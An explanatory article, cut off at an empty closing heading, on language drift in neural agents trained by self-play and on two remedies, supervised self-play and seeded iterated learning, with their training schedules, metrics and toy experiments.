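# Seeded Iterated Learning and Supervised Self-Play as Remedies for Language Drift

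## What is language drift, and what do these two methods do about it?

Language drift is the loss of human grammar or word meaning in artificial agents that first learn a human language and then train together to succeed at a task. The agents, usually a pair of neural networks, start with passable English. As they practise together, their task scores rise but their English gets worse, until their messages work only between the two of them. This makes them unsuitable for bargaining with people, booking tables or taking instructions in ordinary words. Around 2020, researchers developed two general remedies. Supervised self-play (S2P) keeps training the agents on human data while they practise. Seeded iterated learning (SIL) briefly trains a copy of the model on the task, trains the model on the copy's messages, and repeats the cycle.

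### The two-stage recipe

Drift results from a standard way of training. In the first stage, supervised pretraining, a network learns to predict human sentences word by word. This makes it fluent but not very skilled. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people haggled over books, hats and balls, each with private values for the items. Networks that imitated these dialogues wrote fluent English but bargained badly because they gave in too easily.

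Fluent English can fail to communicate what the listener needs, even when a human wrote it. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) had one person send a caption to another, who then had to pick the matching image out of two similar ones. The second person picked correctly 81% of the time when the first sent a random true caption of the target, and 97% of the time when the first could see both images and choose the caption that told them apart. Each condition ran for only 50 rounds. Both used the same stock of human captions, so the improvement came from the choice of caption rather than from any change in the English.

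The second stage, self-play, is meant to teach that choice. The agents interact only with each other and learn from the task reward. Human partners would keep the agents' language close to human language, but training takes thousands of games, and games with people are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, so a second network takes the human's place. In the bargaining task, the self-play agent averaged 7.1 points out of 10 against machines, compared with 4.2 for the imitation-only model. Against people it averaged 4.3, slightly below the imitation-only model's 4.7, partly because more of its negotiations ended without a deal. Lewis and colleagues had to freeze the partner network to get even these results, because the pair diverged from human language when both networks were updated.

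### Why reward leaves the words free

A one-turn sender-receiver game shows the cause of language drift. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) define the game by a set of observations, a set of messages, a set of actions and a reward function. The environment draws an observation *o*. The sender *s* sees it and writes a message *m* = *s*(*o*). The receiver *r* sees only the message and takes an action *a* = *r*(*m*). Both agents then receive the same reward, *R*(*o*, *a*).

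The message affects the reward *R* only through the action it leads to. Suppose the sender sees either a red or a blue card, and the receiver has to point at the same one. They win every round if both use "red" for the red card and "blue" for the blue one, but they also win every round if both swap the two words. The same holds for any vocabulary. If a pair of agents succeeds, the sender can apply a fixed shuffle to its vocabulary, and as long as the receiver undoes the shuffle, every action and reward stays the same. Human usage is therefore one of a huge number of codes that earn the same reward.

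Agents can drift from the human code even though pretraining starts them there, because pretraining is never perfect. Suppose it leaves the sender writing "green" for the blue card. The score rises equally whether the sender goes back to the human word or the receiver learns what this sender means by "green", so the reward doesn't favour the human word. Lu and colleagues tracked a case of this kind in a toy game. After pretraining, the sender's most probable word for one property was the correct one, number 22 in its vocabulary. During self-play, word 21 gradually replaced it.

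Lazaridou and colleagues describe the same process in terms of the network's weights. The updates that improve the task score also change the part of the model that produces English, overwriting what it learned in pretraining. Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Agents with no pretraining show how little language a reward can require. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) had a sender and a receiver play a referential game. The sender sees two images and must send one symbol that lets the receiver pick the target. The images showed 463 kinds of object, and the sender had up to 100 symbols. One type of sender ended up using only two symbols, and the pair still reached 99% success.

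### Forms of drift

Structural drift is damage to grammar. Lu and colleagues give the example of "is it a cat?" shrinking to "is cat?", which a partner in a guessing game can answer just as well. Semantic drift is a change in what a word stands for, as when "an old teaching" comes to mean an old man. The two often occur together. Brandizzi's 2023 review of the field, *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, reproduces a message from a 2019 translation experiment by Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela that begins "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeats the last word five more times. A version of the system with extra constraints on grammar and meaning produced a sentence about an old man in a black jacket.

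The literature is less settled on a third kind of drift. Brandizzi describes pragmatic drift, in which a person interprets a message differently from the sender's usual partner because the sender and that partner have adapted to each other. Lu and colleagues instead list functional drift, in which words lead to unexpected actions, such as when an agent agrees to a deal and then carries out a different trade. Both kinds can occur without any visible fault in the sentence itself, and the usual automatic measures were not designed to detect them.

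### Training and measuring with words

Both remedies, and most of the experiments on them, rely on a handful of standard tools.

*Cross-entropy* is the loss used in supervised training. At each position in a human sentence, the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the human wrote, summed over the sentence. A word given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training lowers this total, so the network learns to assign higher probability to human wording.

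*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) uses the same arithmetic as a measurement. Lu and colleagues take the English that a sender produces during the game and score it with a separate language model trained on human image captions. A low NLL means that the English looks ordinary but not that it is correct, since "a man is sitting on a bench" scores well whatever the picture shows. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) also measured the probability the sender assigned to human translations. A sender that has narrowed its output to a small set of safe sentences can do well on the first test and poorly on the second.

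*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. If a reference model *Q* splits its probability evenly between two words and the agent *P* splits it 90 to 10, then KL(*P*‖*Q*) is about 0.37 and KL(*Q*‖*P*) is about 0.51. KL(*P*‖*Q*) mainly penalizes the agent for writing things the reference would rarely write, while KL(*Q*‖*P*) mainly penalizes it for neglecting things the reference does write. A KL penalty adds one of these numbers to the training loss, so the loss rises as the agent moves away from the reference.

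*BLEU* is the usual automatic score for translation. It counts how many of the word sequences in a machine's output, from one to four words long, also occur in a human translation of the same sentence, and it penalizes output that is too short. Papers on drift report it on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU is crude, since a good paraphrase can score badly, but both broken grammar and wrong words lower the score.

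The last tool, the *Gumbel-softmax straight-through estimator*, takes more explaining. Networks learn by gradients: one computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and moves the weights accordingly. A word blocks this computation. If the sender's weights move a little, the chosen word usually stays exactly the same, and now and then it jumps to another one; there is no slope to follow. The estimator gets round the block in two steps. First, it takes the sender's log-probability for each word, adds random noise *g* from a particular distribution (the Gumbel), divides by a temperature τ and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

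*y* = softmax[(log *s*(*w*) + *g*) / τ]

The word with the largest weight becomes the message. Because of the noise, picking this word amounts to drawing one at random from the sender's own probabilities. When the gradient comes back from the receiver, the calculation treats the hard choice of word as if it had been the soft list *y*, which does have a slope. The receiver therefore reads a real word, and the sender still gets an approximate gradient.

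An older method, REINFORCE, needs no such approximation. It tries out messages and makes the rewarded ones more probable. Lu and colleagues preferred the Gumbel method because REINFORCE's estimates are noisy, but the Gumbel method does not protect against drift. Its gradient passes through the receiver before reaching the sender, so it reflects which word that particular receiver, with any idiosyncrasies it has developed, would have handled better.

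### The object-naming game

Nobody can measure exactly how far a message has drifted from real English, so several of the experiments use a small artificial game where the "human" language is a fixed table. An object has *p* properties, such as colour, shape and shading, and each property takes one of *t* values. Every value of every property has its own word, for *p* × *t* words in all. The sender describes an object with *p* words, one for each property, such as "blue, triangle, shaded", and the receiver must reconstruct the object from the message. If the words are numbered and *t* is 5, an object with values 2, 4 and 1 gets the message 2, 9, 11, because the second property uses words 6 to 10 and the third uses 11 to 15.

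With *p* properties that each take *t* values, the number of possible objects is *t* to the power *p*, which grows much faster than the vocabulary. Lu and colleagues used five properties with five values each, giving 3,125 objects and 25 words. A sender can name objects it has never seen if it has learned the rule, but not if it has memorised whole messages.

Two scores measure success and faithfulness separately, both on objects held out from training. The task score is the share of properties that the receiver gets right, and the language score is the share of the sender's words that match the table. If both agents consistently swap "red" and "blue", their task score stays perfect, but their language score falls because the sender uses the wrong color word for every red or blue object. As Lu and colleagues point out, the game has no ambiguous words or realistic word frequencies. It can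 therefore show that a method works in principle, but not much about English.

### The two remedies

Supervised self-play puts human data back into training without changing the agents or the game. In one version, every update minimises the task loss plus a weight α times the cross-entropy on human sentences. In another, the agents alternate between batches of self-play and batches of supervised learning on some schedule. *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) explains the combination in terms of two constraints: the agents' final language should agree with the human examples and earn a high reward. Many languages satisfy either constraint alone, because a small dataset provides no evidence about the words it lacks, and a language and its shuffled versions earn the same reward, as the card game showed.

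Seeded iterated learning uses human data only in pretraining, which produces the first student. In each generation, a copy of the student becomes the teacher by training on the task for a limited number of steps. The teacher then writes messages for a set of observations, and the student learns to reproduce them by ordinary supervised learning, again for a limited number of steps. The improved student is then copied to start the next generation. The final sender is never updated directly from the task reward and learns about the task only through the teachers' messages. The method relies on the expectation that useful and regular language habits will pass from teacher to student better than private ones.

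S2P changes the loss or the training schedule, while SIL changes which model learns from which. S2P needs the human dataset throughout training and, as Lu and colleagues object, depends heavily on its quality, which is a problem when the data is noisy, scarce or only loosely related to the task. SIL generates its own training data as it goes, but it then has no human data to correct mistakes the student has picked up.

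### How the methods developed

Researchers mixed games with human data before either method was named. In a 2016 referential game by Lazaridou and colleagues, the sender switched at random, with equal probability, between playing and labelling images with their English names. The agents started from scratch, so the labelling was meant to give them a language rather than preserve one, and it partly succeeded. For targets whose names it had practised, the sender used the right name in 47% of cases, compared with 1% by chance. On a second set of images, mostly of things outside its vocabulary, people who saw only the sender's word picked the right image 68% of the time. When the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, all ten people asked picked the right image.

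Lewis and colleagues applied the idea to agents that already knew English, making one supervised update after every four self-play updates. In the workshop paper *Seeded self-play for language learning* (2019), Gupta, Lowe and colleagues alternated imitation with task training and used S2P to stand for "seeded self-play". They mainly wanted to produce many slightly different populations of agents, so that another agent could practise learning new languages quickly from them; curing drift was a lesser aim. Lowe and colleagues, much the same team, then used S2P for "supervised self-play", a name they introduced for any method that combines supervised and self-play updates, and systematically compared the possible schedules.

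A Montreal group with co-authors at DeepMind and Google then introduced SIL in 2020. They based it on iterated learning, a cognitive science model of how languages change as each generation learns from the last, and treated S2P as the baseline to beat. Later that year they reported that each method had a weakness, and proposed supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL), in which the SIL teacher trains with the S2P loss.

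## How should self-play and training on human data be ordered and mixed?

The best-supported approach is to train on human data first and then keep returning to it between rounds of self-play. The evidence comes mostly from Lowe and colleagues, who compared six ways of ordering supervised and self-play updates in two small games.

### Two constraints on the target language

Supervised self-play (S2P), as Lowe and colleagues define it, needs an environment with a reward function, at least one agent that can send messages, and a dataset, *D*, of experts playing the game in the target language, *L\**. A language is a set of possible messages plus, in effect, the probability that a speaker would use each message for each observation. In a game about photographs, for example, English is the mapping from pictures to captions. The aim is to train an agent that, on observations *D* doesn't contain,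 scores well with a partner who speaks *L\**.

*L\** has to agree with *D* and earn a high reward, so finding it is loosely a constrained optimization problem, and enforcing both constraints should work better than enforcing one.

Suppose the sender has ten words for ten colours, and the human data covers four of the colours. The data alone allows any of the ten words for each of the other six colours, which gives 10⁶ (one million) possible codes. The task alone requires only that no two colours share a word, which allows 10! = 3,628,800 codes. With both constraints, the other six colours must each take a different one of the six remaining words, which leaves only 6! = 720 codes.

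Self-play rules out codes that fit the human data but fail at the game, which is why it can move agents closer to human language even though it also causes drift. It can't distinguish among the remaining 720 codes, because they all earn full reward. Narrowing those down takes more human data, or some regularity in the language that the agents can extend to new cases.

### Six schedules and a weighted sum

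Two of the schedules use each kind of training once. In *self-play then supervision*, the agents start with random weights and play until their task score stops improving. They then train on the human data until the receiver stops improving on a held-out part of it. Researchers in emergent communication, the study of languages that networks invent for themselves, have often envisioned this order, with agents first inventing a language and researchers then translating it. *Supervision then self-play* runs the same two stages in the opposite order.

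*Random alternation* picks the type of update at random at every step instead of training in blocks. It makes a supervised update with probability *q* and a self-play update otherwise, and continues until both losses settle. Lowe and colleagues took this schedule from Lazaridou and colleagues, who set *q* to 0.5. Lowe and colleagues set it to 0.75, so their agents made about three supervised updates for each self-play update.

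*Fixed alternation* starts with supervised pretraining of both agents, which then alternate between *l* self-play updates and *m* supervised ones. Lowe and colleagues tried blocks of up to 50 self-play and 70 supervised updates. Lewis and colleagues had trained their bargaining agents with four self-play updates for every supervised one, but the supervised updates had five times the learning rate (0.5 against 0.1), so supervision had more influence than the ratio suggests.

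That schedule slowed the drift but didn't fully stop it. Lewis and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among as it predicts each word of human text. Perplexity rose from 5.47 for the imitation-only model to 5.86 after the mixed training. They add that a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean worse English, because a tougher negotiator would also choose to say different things.

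The last two schedules add freezing to fixed alternation. In *alternation with a frozen sender*, the sender's weights stop changing after the initial supervised training, so its language can't drift. Self-play then trains only the receiver, using the sender's messages. Lowe and colleagues based this on the bargaining experiment, where the freezing was slightly different. Each agent there both read and wrote, and Lewis and colleagues froze one whole agent while the other could still change its wording.

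A permanently frozen sender also can't learn to say anything more useful. Lowe and colleagues found that their frozen-sender agents did poorly in self-play, so they introduced *alternation with random freezing*. A fair coin flip decides whether the sender learns or stays fixed, in both self-play and supervised updates. In a translation experiment by Lu and colleagues, the task score rose less than half as much with a frozen sender as it did when both agents could change, although the unfrozen pair's English drifted badly.

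Instead of taking turns, the two kinds of training can share every update. The loss is then a weighted sum of the task loss and the cross-entropy on human data:

*L* = *L*(interactive) + α *L*(supervised)

When α is zero, training is plain self-play. Each agent has its own supervised term. In the translation game of Lu and colleagues, the sender translates French into English and the receiver translates that English into German. The sender's supervised term uses French sentences with human English translations, and the receiver's uses English sentences with human German translations. Training for 200,000 steps took 24 hours with the supervised term and 17 hours without it.

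Alternation and the weighted sum are close relatives. If the learning rates are small, a block of *l* self-play updates and *m* supervised updates moves the weights about as far as a run of weighted-sum updates with

α ≈ (*m* × supervised learning rate) / (*l* × self-play learning rate)

For the bargaining schedule, this gives (1 × 0.5) / (4 × 0.1), or 1.25, which is near the default of 1 used by Lu and colleagues. The comparison is rough because it ignores batch sizes and the limits Lewis and colleagues put on the size of each update. Still, *l*, *m* and α all adjust the same balance. Raising α keeps the messages closer to the human data but, past a point, lowers the task score.

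When self-play alternates with supervised training, the agents can drift during a long block of self-play because nothing holds them to the human data. A weighted sum of the two losses trains on both at every step, which makes training smoother. But the two gradients can conflict, and in long translation runs with the weighted sum, the language score eventually collapsed.

### The two test games

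Lowe and colleagues tested S2P on one artificial language and on English captions. *Object reconstruction* is the object-naming game with six properties of ten values each, which makes a million possible objects and 60 words. The score is the number of target-language examples the agents need for the receiver to reach 95% accuracy on unseen objects, so lower is better. The networks have only two linear layers and 200 hidden units.

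In the *image-based referential game*, the sender sees a photograph and writes up to 15 words. The receiver has to find that photograph among nine randomly drawn distractors, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The human data consists of 1,000 or 10,000 captions from MS COCO and Flickr30k, two public collections of photographs with English captions written by people.

The game uses limited English. Its vocabulary holds 100 words, and Lowe and colleagues kept captions even when up to 30% of their words fell outside that list and were therefore unreadable. Random distractors also make the game easier, since mentioning a dog will often be enough when the other nine photographs show something else.

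Lowe and colleagues evaluated only the receiver, measuring how accurately it acted on messages in the target language from an "expert". The experts were datasets, not live people: the fixed word table in the object game and stored captions in the image game. The team notes that the same approach could train a sender, but they left that for later work. Their results therefore concern how well an agent understands human language. Drift in the sender's messages affects these results only through the receiver that trained with it.

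### Why human data should come first

Lowe and colleagues compared training on all the human examples before self-play, training on all of them after it, and several mixtures. In the mixtures, the agents combined self-play with supervision on some of the human examples, saving the rest for a final round of supervised training. In both games, agents did best when all the human examples came before any self-play. This order needed the fewest examples in the object game and gave the highest accuracy for a total of 10,000 captions in the image game. The result contradicts the plan of inventing a language first and translating it later, though Lowe and colleagues concede that it may look like common sense. They give three reasons for it.

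Two untrained agents struggle to invent a language because they begin with random messages and random actions. The receiver loses nothing by ignoring messages that carry no information, and the sender gains nothing by making them informative while the receiver ignores them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which neither agent can do better by changing alone. Pretraining on human data gives the pair a working code to start from.

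In the object game, S2P beat plain supervised learning only when the agents had at least 17 human examples before self-play began. With fewer, they invented a language too different from the target to help them learn it. If the examples were random, 17 would cover about 50 of the 60 words on average, so the agents would have needed to see most of the vocabulary before self-play helped.

The image game showed a similar effect with populations of 50 agents, which the team merged into a single agent. Whether the population started with 1,000 or 10,000 human captions, the merged agent could play with members of its population that it hadn't trained with. But the one from the 10,000-caption population did much better with human captions. Agents can therefore communicate well with each other in a language that still differs from English, and more human data at the start reduces the difference.

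The remaining reason concerns the training procedure. Lowe and colleagues tested whether invented languages are a poor starting point only because they lack the structure of human ones. They wrote a program that generated ideal languages for the object game, instead of having agents invent them. Each language had exactly the target's structure, with one word per value, but the words and the order of the properties were shuffled. The researchers merged 50 agents that spoke these languages into one and trained it on examples of the target. It needed about three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as an agent merged from 50 that had started with the human data.

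An ideal learner would have done better by inferring that all 50 languages gave every value its own word, then using the examples only to find out which word went with which value. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't extract a rule like that. Lowe and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods, which would keep a range of candidate languages and narrow it as examples arrive.

### A worked example with one property

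To see what goes wrong, the researchers reduced the object game to one property with ten values and ten words. The human data covered four of the words.

When self-play came first, the agents reliably found a code that solved the game. Suppose that in this code word 7 means red and word 2 means grey, while in the target language word 2 means red. Supervised training changes word 2 to mean red, but the human examples don't include word 7, so it still means red too. The receiver then understands two words for red and none for grey. The new code agrees with every human example but no longer solves the game. Supervised learning has no term that makes different words stand for different values, so each correction can break a part of the code that worked.

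If supervised training comes first, the agent begins self-play with the four human words already correct. An agent that speaks the target language can win the game, so the reward doesn't push it to abandon those words. The reward does penalize using one word for two values, so the agent learns to spread the remaining words over the remaining values. Lowe and colleagues write that self-play "fills in the gaps". The agent ends up with a code that solves the game and agrees with the data.

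However, the words filled in by self-play may not match the human ones. With four words fixed and six left over, all 720 ways to assign the remaining words win equally often, so in a game this small a human partner would find the first four words familiar and most of the others wrong. Self-play makes the code coherent, but agents can guess the human word for an unseen value only if the language has a pattern they can infer it from.

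*Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) independently supports the same conclusion. It trained agents with an "oracle", a program that uses a fixed language, and limited how many examples the agents could see. Self-play was more literal here than in the other experiments, because each agent had a sending half and a receiving half and practised by sending messages to itself. When the oracle's only feedback was whether the agent had succeeded, no amount of self-play made up for the shortage of examples. The results changed once the agent could also store the oracle's messages and learn to reproduce them, which adds a supervised loss much like the one in S2P.

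In a game with 30 words and three-word descriptions, the agents then reached 42 to 55% accuracy on new objects with ten examples, depending on their role, and 87 to 98% with 50, compared with 20% for guessing. Most of the learning happened during self-play. The agents overused a few words beforehand, but afterward the right vocabulary was recognizable with ten examples and clear with 50.

The gains were smaller on a second, more realistic dataset. Its objects, such as pelicans and forks, had 597 possible attributes, and the oracle mentioned only the most informative ones, as people do. Fifty examples gave 50 to 62% on this dataset.

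### Why human data has to return

Starting with human data is still right, but the schedule comparison on images shows that one block of supervision at the start is too little. Following it with one block of self-play did much worse than any other option Lowe and colleagues compared. Fixed alternation, which did better, also starts with the human data but returns to the same captions after each round of self-play.

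A plot of the score on human captions against the self-play score during fixed alternation shows why. Most rounds of self-play lower the score on human captions, and the next supervised round raises it again, usually to a higher level than before. Agents that stop after one long block of self-play stop when their score on human captions has dropped, before a supervised round can raise it.

The single-pass schedule worked better in the object game than with captions, probably because the object game's target language is perfect for the task. Once the agents use the right word, no other word can get a higher reward. Captions suit their task less well because someone who wrote "a man on a street" wasn't trying to distinguish that photograph from nine others, so agents can often raise their reward by departing from how people write them.

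Lowe and colleagues interpret self-play as a regularizer, something in training that steers a network away from solutions that fit its data but work badly on new cases. A receiver can fit 1,000 captions in many ways, some of which fail at the game. Self-play moves the receiver away from those, supervision keeps it consistent with the captions, and over many rounds it settles on a solution that satisfies both. Fixed alternation between self-play and supervision beat purely supervised training with 1,000 captions and with 10,000. This is consistent with their interpretation but doesn't prove it, because self-play also gives the receiver many more games to practise on, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

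Lu and colleagues describe the same arrangement as a defence against catastrophic forgetting. S2P is then a form of rehearsal, in which the network keeps training on old material, here English, while it learns something new. The supervised term also acts as a KL penalty, because minimising cross-entropy on human text is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the human distribution to the agent's. The rehearsal view fits the zigzag at least as well, and it suggests that S2P protects only the language covered by the human examples. Lu and colleagues saw S2P's language score become unstable late in their own object-naming game, and suspected that the agents had overfitted a small set of human examples.

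Apart from the single pass, which failed, the schedules performed similarly. Freezing the sender helped slightly on human captions and made training converge faster, which Lowe and colleagues attribute to less drift in each round of self-play. They consider the differences relatively small overall and doubt that the ranking would hold in another domain. Lovering and Pavlick also found that their agents did well without a special schedule, although their basic procedure already alternated exchanges with the oracle and bouts of self-play. There is good reason to start S2P on a new task with human data and return to it often, but little evidence for any particular ratio of human data to self-play.

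### Training a population

Even with a good schedule, training can produce many different agents. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 S2P agents on the same 10,000 captions, starting each from different random weights. The agents' predictions disagreed on many images. When the agents swapped partners, scores varied across pairings, and agents tended to do slightly better with the partner they had trained with. Each pair had developed some private conventions that the data and the task allowed.

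*Population-based S2P* uses this disagreement. It first trains the 50 agents, then distils them into one by training a new "student" network to reproduce their predictions. The simpler alternative is an ensemble, which keeps all 50 and lets them vote on each image. On images, the distilled student clearly beat a single S2P agent, and the ensemble did better still.

A plausible explanation is that the agents share what they learned from the captions but differ in their idiosyncrasies, so combining them reinforces the shared knowledge and averages out the idiosyncrasies. Both methods take a lot of compute, since distillation requires training 50 agents to obtain one, and an ensemble has to run all 50 for every answer. The ensemble also outperforms the distilled student, which means that the student lost part of what the population had learned.

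Random starting weights may be a weak source of variety. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, argue that agents in a fixed population grow more alike during training until they all share the same conventions. They instead build the population step by step. A sender and a receiver first learn from human data and go into a pool. A separate "meta-receiver" then trains with every sender in the pool, using a method that looks for starting weights that one small update can adapt to a given partner. A "meta-sender" does the same with the receivers. Next, the newest sender plays with the meta-receiver, trains on the human data again, and joins the pool as a new member. A new receiver joins in the corresponding way. The cycle repeats until the two meta-agents stop improving, after which the meta-agents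 train on human data once more.

Each new member of the pool therefore goes through self-play and then supervision, as in fixed alternation, but its partner has already adapted to all the earlier members. Gupta and colleagues used 5,000 human descriptions in each of two games. One was the usual game of picking the right photograph out of ten. In the other, the sender described an English sentence in German, and the receiver had to pick it out of 15 similar sentences. Gupta and colleagues report that their agents outperformed earlier methods both with their training partners and with people. They tested both senders and receivers with human partners.

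## How does seeded iterated learning work?

Seeded iterated learning (SIL) separates the model that practises the task from the model that the researchers keep. Lu and colleagues wrote the procedure for a sender and a receiver, each with a student and a teacher version, so it involves four networks. The students last through all of training, while the teachers last for one generation. The method also needs a reward and a supply of observations.

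### One generation, step by step

Before the first generation, the pretrained sender and receiver become the student pair. Every generation then goes through the same steps.

*Copy the students.* The algorithm copies the student sender's weights into the teacher sender and the student receiver's weights into the teacher receiver.

The two teachers train on the task by playing the game together for *k*₁ steps, both updating their weights to raise the reward. This is ordinary self-play, which has no mechanism to prevent language drift. The students' weights don't change during this phase.

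*The student sender imitates the teacher sender.* For *k*₂ steps, the teacher sender writes messages for batches of observations, and the student sender trains to reproduce them. The teacher's weights are now fixed. It writes by greedy sampling, always picking its most probable next word. During play, the same network draws words at random according to its probabilities, so it might write "blue" 60% of the time and "green" 40% of the time for the same card. With greedy sampling, it writes "blue" every time.

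*Adapt the student receiver.* The student receiver has not yet been trained on the student sender's new wording. The algorithm therefore freezes the student sender and trains the student receiver for *k*₂′ steps to act correctly on its messages. It then discards the teachers and carries the students into the next generation. The cycle repeats until the scores stabilize or training reaches a set number of steps.

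In their follow-up paper, Lu and colleagues write the two main losses as

*L*(teacher) = *L*(interactive)

*L*(student) = *L*(cross-entropy on the teacher's messages)

The cross-entropy is calculated as in supervised pretraining, with the teacher's words in place of human ones. The follow-up also states that the student never trains on the interactive loss, but this is true only of the student sender, because the student receiver trains on task reward. That can't change the language directly, since the sender is frozen at the time, but the receiver will learn to understand whatever the sender writes, whether or not it resembles human language.

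### Following one object

The object-naming game makes it possible to trace a generation word by word. In the version with five properties of five values each, the correct message for an object with the values 2, 4, 1, 3 and 2 is 2, 9, 11, 18, 22. Suppose the student learned the first three words in pretraining but is still unsure about the last two. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

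| Stage | Fourth word (correct: 18) | Fifth word (correct: 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Student sender at the start | 17 at 50%, 18 at 40% | 22 at 80%, 21 at 15% |
| Teacher sender after task training | 18 at 70%, 17 at 25% | 22 at 60%, 21 at 35% |
| Message the teacher writes | 18 | 22 |
| Student sender after imitation | 18 at 75%, 17 at 20% | 22 at 90%, 21 at 5% |

At the start, the student sender's most probable fourth word is 17, which stands for the wrong value. If the receiver interprets the words using the human table, it gets four of the five properties right.

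Task training has two effects on the teacher. The gradient that comes back through the teacher receiver pushes the teacher sender from 17 towards 18, which would have worked better. The teacher receiver has also started to accept word 21 where the human table has 22, and the teacher sender has started to use it, so the two are beginning to form a private convention.

The teacher's written message contains the correction but not the slip, because 22 is still more probable than 21. The student sender learns 18 and gets more practice with 22. The task training that made 21 more likely never updated the student's weights.

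The student receiver already reads 18 correctly, so it has little left to learn here. If the student sender had kept writing 17, the receiver would have learned to read 17 as the third value instead. The task score would still have risen, but the language would not have improved.

The outcome depends on when task training stops. If the teachers had played until 21 was at 55% and 22 at 40%, the message would have ended in 21, and the student would have learned the private word as readily as it learned the correct one. Nothing in later generations would show that the word was wrong.

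### Where each student starts

"Seeded" means that the first student already knows human language. In classical iterated learning, every generation's learner starts without language. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) applied the classical version to neural networks in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*. They reset the sender and receiver to random weights at the start of each generation. The new sender trained on messages saved from the previous generation, the new receiver learned by playing the game with that sender, and then both learned by playing together. Finally, the sender wrote a message for every object to pass to the next generation.

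The first generation's messages were random because Ren and colleagues wanted to see whether a structured language would appear without human examples. Over 80 generations, the agents they reset developed more regular languages than those they never reset. Accuracy dropped at the start of each generation because the new agents couldn't fully relearn the old language from the saved messages, but it recovered to nearly perfect by the end.

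Resetting to random weights suits that purpose but would defeat SIL's, because a long chain of such learners loses its first language. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises a proof of this by Griffiths and Kalish. The proof assumes that each learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the language from the previous learner's output, starting from a prior, which is a set of expectations about what languages are like. As the chain grows, the languages it produces come to depend only on the prior. Lu and colleagues reason that a network with random weights has a roughly uniform prior, which favours English no more than any other code, so the pretrained language would disappear.

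The theory suggests starting every new student from the pretrained model, so that each has a prior that favours human language. Lu and colleagues tried this and found that the task score quickly levelled off. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that each student then has only *k*₂ steps of imitation, starting from the pretrained model, to relearn what earlier students learned about the task. Anything it can't relearn in that time is lost.

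SIL therefore uses the pretrained model once, for the first student. Each later student continues from the one before, so small gains can add up over many generations. In the traced example, the next generation would begin with 18 already in place and could work on another word.

The drawback is that mistakes can add up too, because the student never returns to a fixed point. Still, there is some theoretical reason to think a chain can stay near its first language. Chazelle and Wang (2017), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that an idealised chain can sustain a language if the training sessions lengthen slightly and steadily. Lu and colleagues add that students must stay close to their teachers, and that the number of training examples needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of generations. But they keep *k*₂ constant, because longer imitation on a limited set of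 observations might cause overfitting. The proofs guided the design of SIL but don't guarantee that it works, since its networks, as Lu and colleagues note, aren't the perfect Bayesian learners of the theory.

The same choice arises in recent experiments that train large language models on their own output, where each generation can start from the base model or from the previous generation's model. Guo and colleagues ran chains of ten generations and fine-tuned the same base model afresh each time, so that they could measure how the text degrades separately from gradual changes to the weights. *Break Step* (2026) compared the two starting points for one model, StableLM-2-1.6B. When each generation continued from the previous generation's model, the diversity and perplexity of the output after three generations matched those of a chain restarted from the base, and they stayed level up to the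 fifth. These chains are only weak evidence about SIL, because they had no task reward influencing the wording, whereas in SIL the teacher starts drifting again in every generation.

Ren and colleagues called their algorithm neural iterated learning (NIL). Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) used the same name in *Countering Language Drift with Neural Iterated Learning* for what became SIL, and the label NIL still appears in some of their published results.

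### The object-naming experiment

Lu and colleagues first tested SIL on the object-naming game, which they call the Lewis game after David Lewis, a philosopher who studied how conventions arise. Of the 3,125 possible objects, the agents saw ten with correct messages during pretraining and another 30 without messages during interactive training. The remaining 3,100 or so were for testing. Each agent was a small network with two layers and 200 hidden units.

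After pretraining, the task score and the language score were both around 65%, so the agents knew a good part of the language and had room to improve at the game. Lu and colleagues then compared SIL, with *k*₁ = 1,000 and *k*₂ = *k*₂′ = 400, with three alternatives: plain self-play from the same pretrained agents, S2P with the weighted-sum loss, and self-play from random weights, in which the agents had to invent a language. They averaged the results over four runs.

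SIL, plain self-play and S2P all reached a perfect task score on the 30 objects they trained with, but on the test objects SIL had clearly higher task and language scores than the other two. Since most of the test objects were new combinations, the SIL pair must have learned something close to the general rule.

Plain self-play and S2P also raised both scores above their starting level. So self-play alone brought the sender closer to the human language overall, which fits Lowe and colleagues' finding that the task can fill gaps in the human data. But with both methods the task score ended up higher than the language score, which is the sign of drift in this game.

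The agents that started from random weights had a language score close to zero, as expected, since a sender that picked among the 25 words at random would match the table about 4% of the time. These agents also used the same word for several values. Their task score on the test objects was slightly lower than that of plain self-play, so some knowledge of a regular language seems to help agents handle new objects even after that language has partly drifted.

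SIL used a learning rate of 0.0001, while the alternatives used 0.001 because they scored better with it. In the main comparison, SIL also used a Gumbel temperature of 10 and the others used 1, again because these values worked best for them. The temperature affects how the sender's approximate gradient is spread over the words it didn't choose. Raising the temperature to 10 lowered both scores for plain self-play and S2P, while SIL did equally well at 1 and at 10. SIL did better than the others at every temperature Lu and colleagues tried.

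### What ten labelled objects can teach

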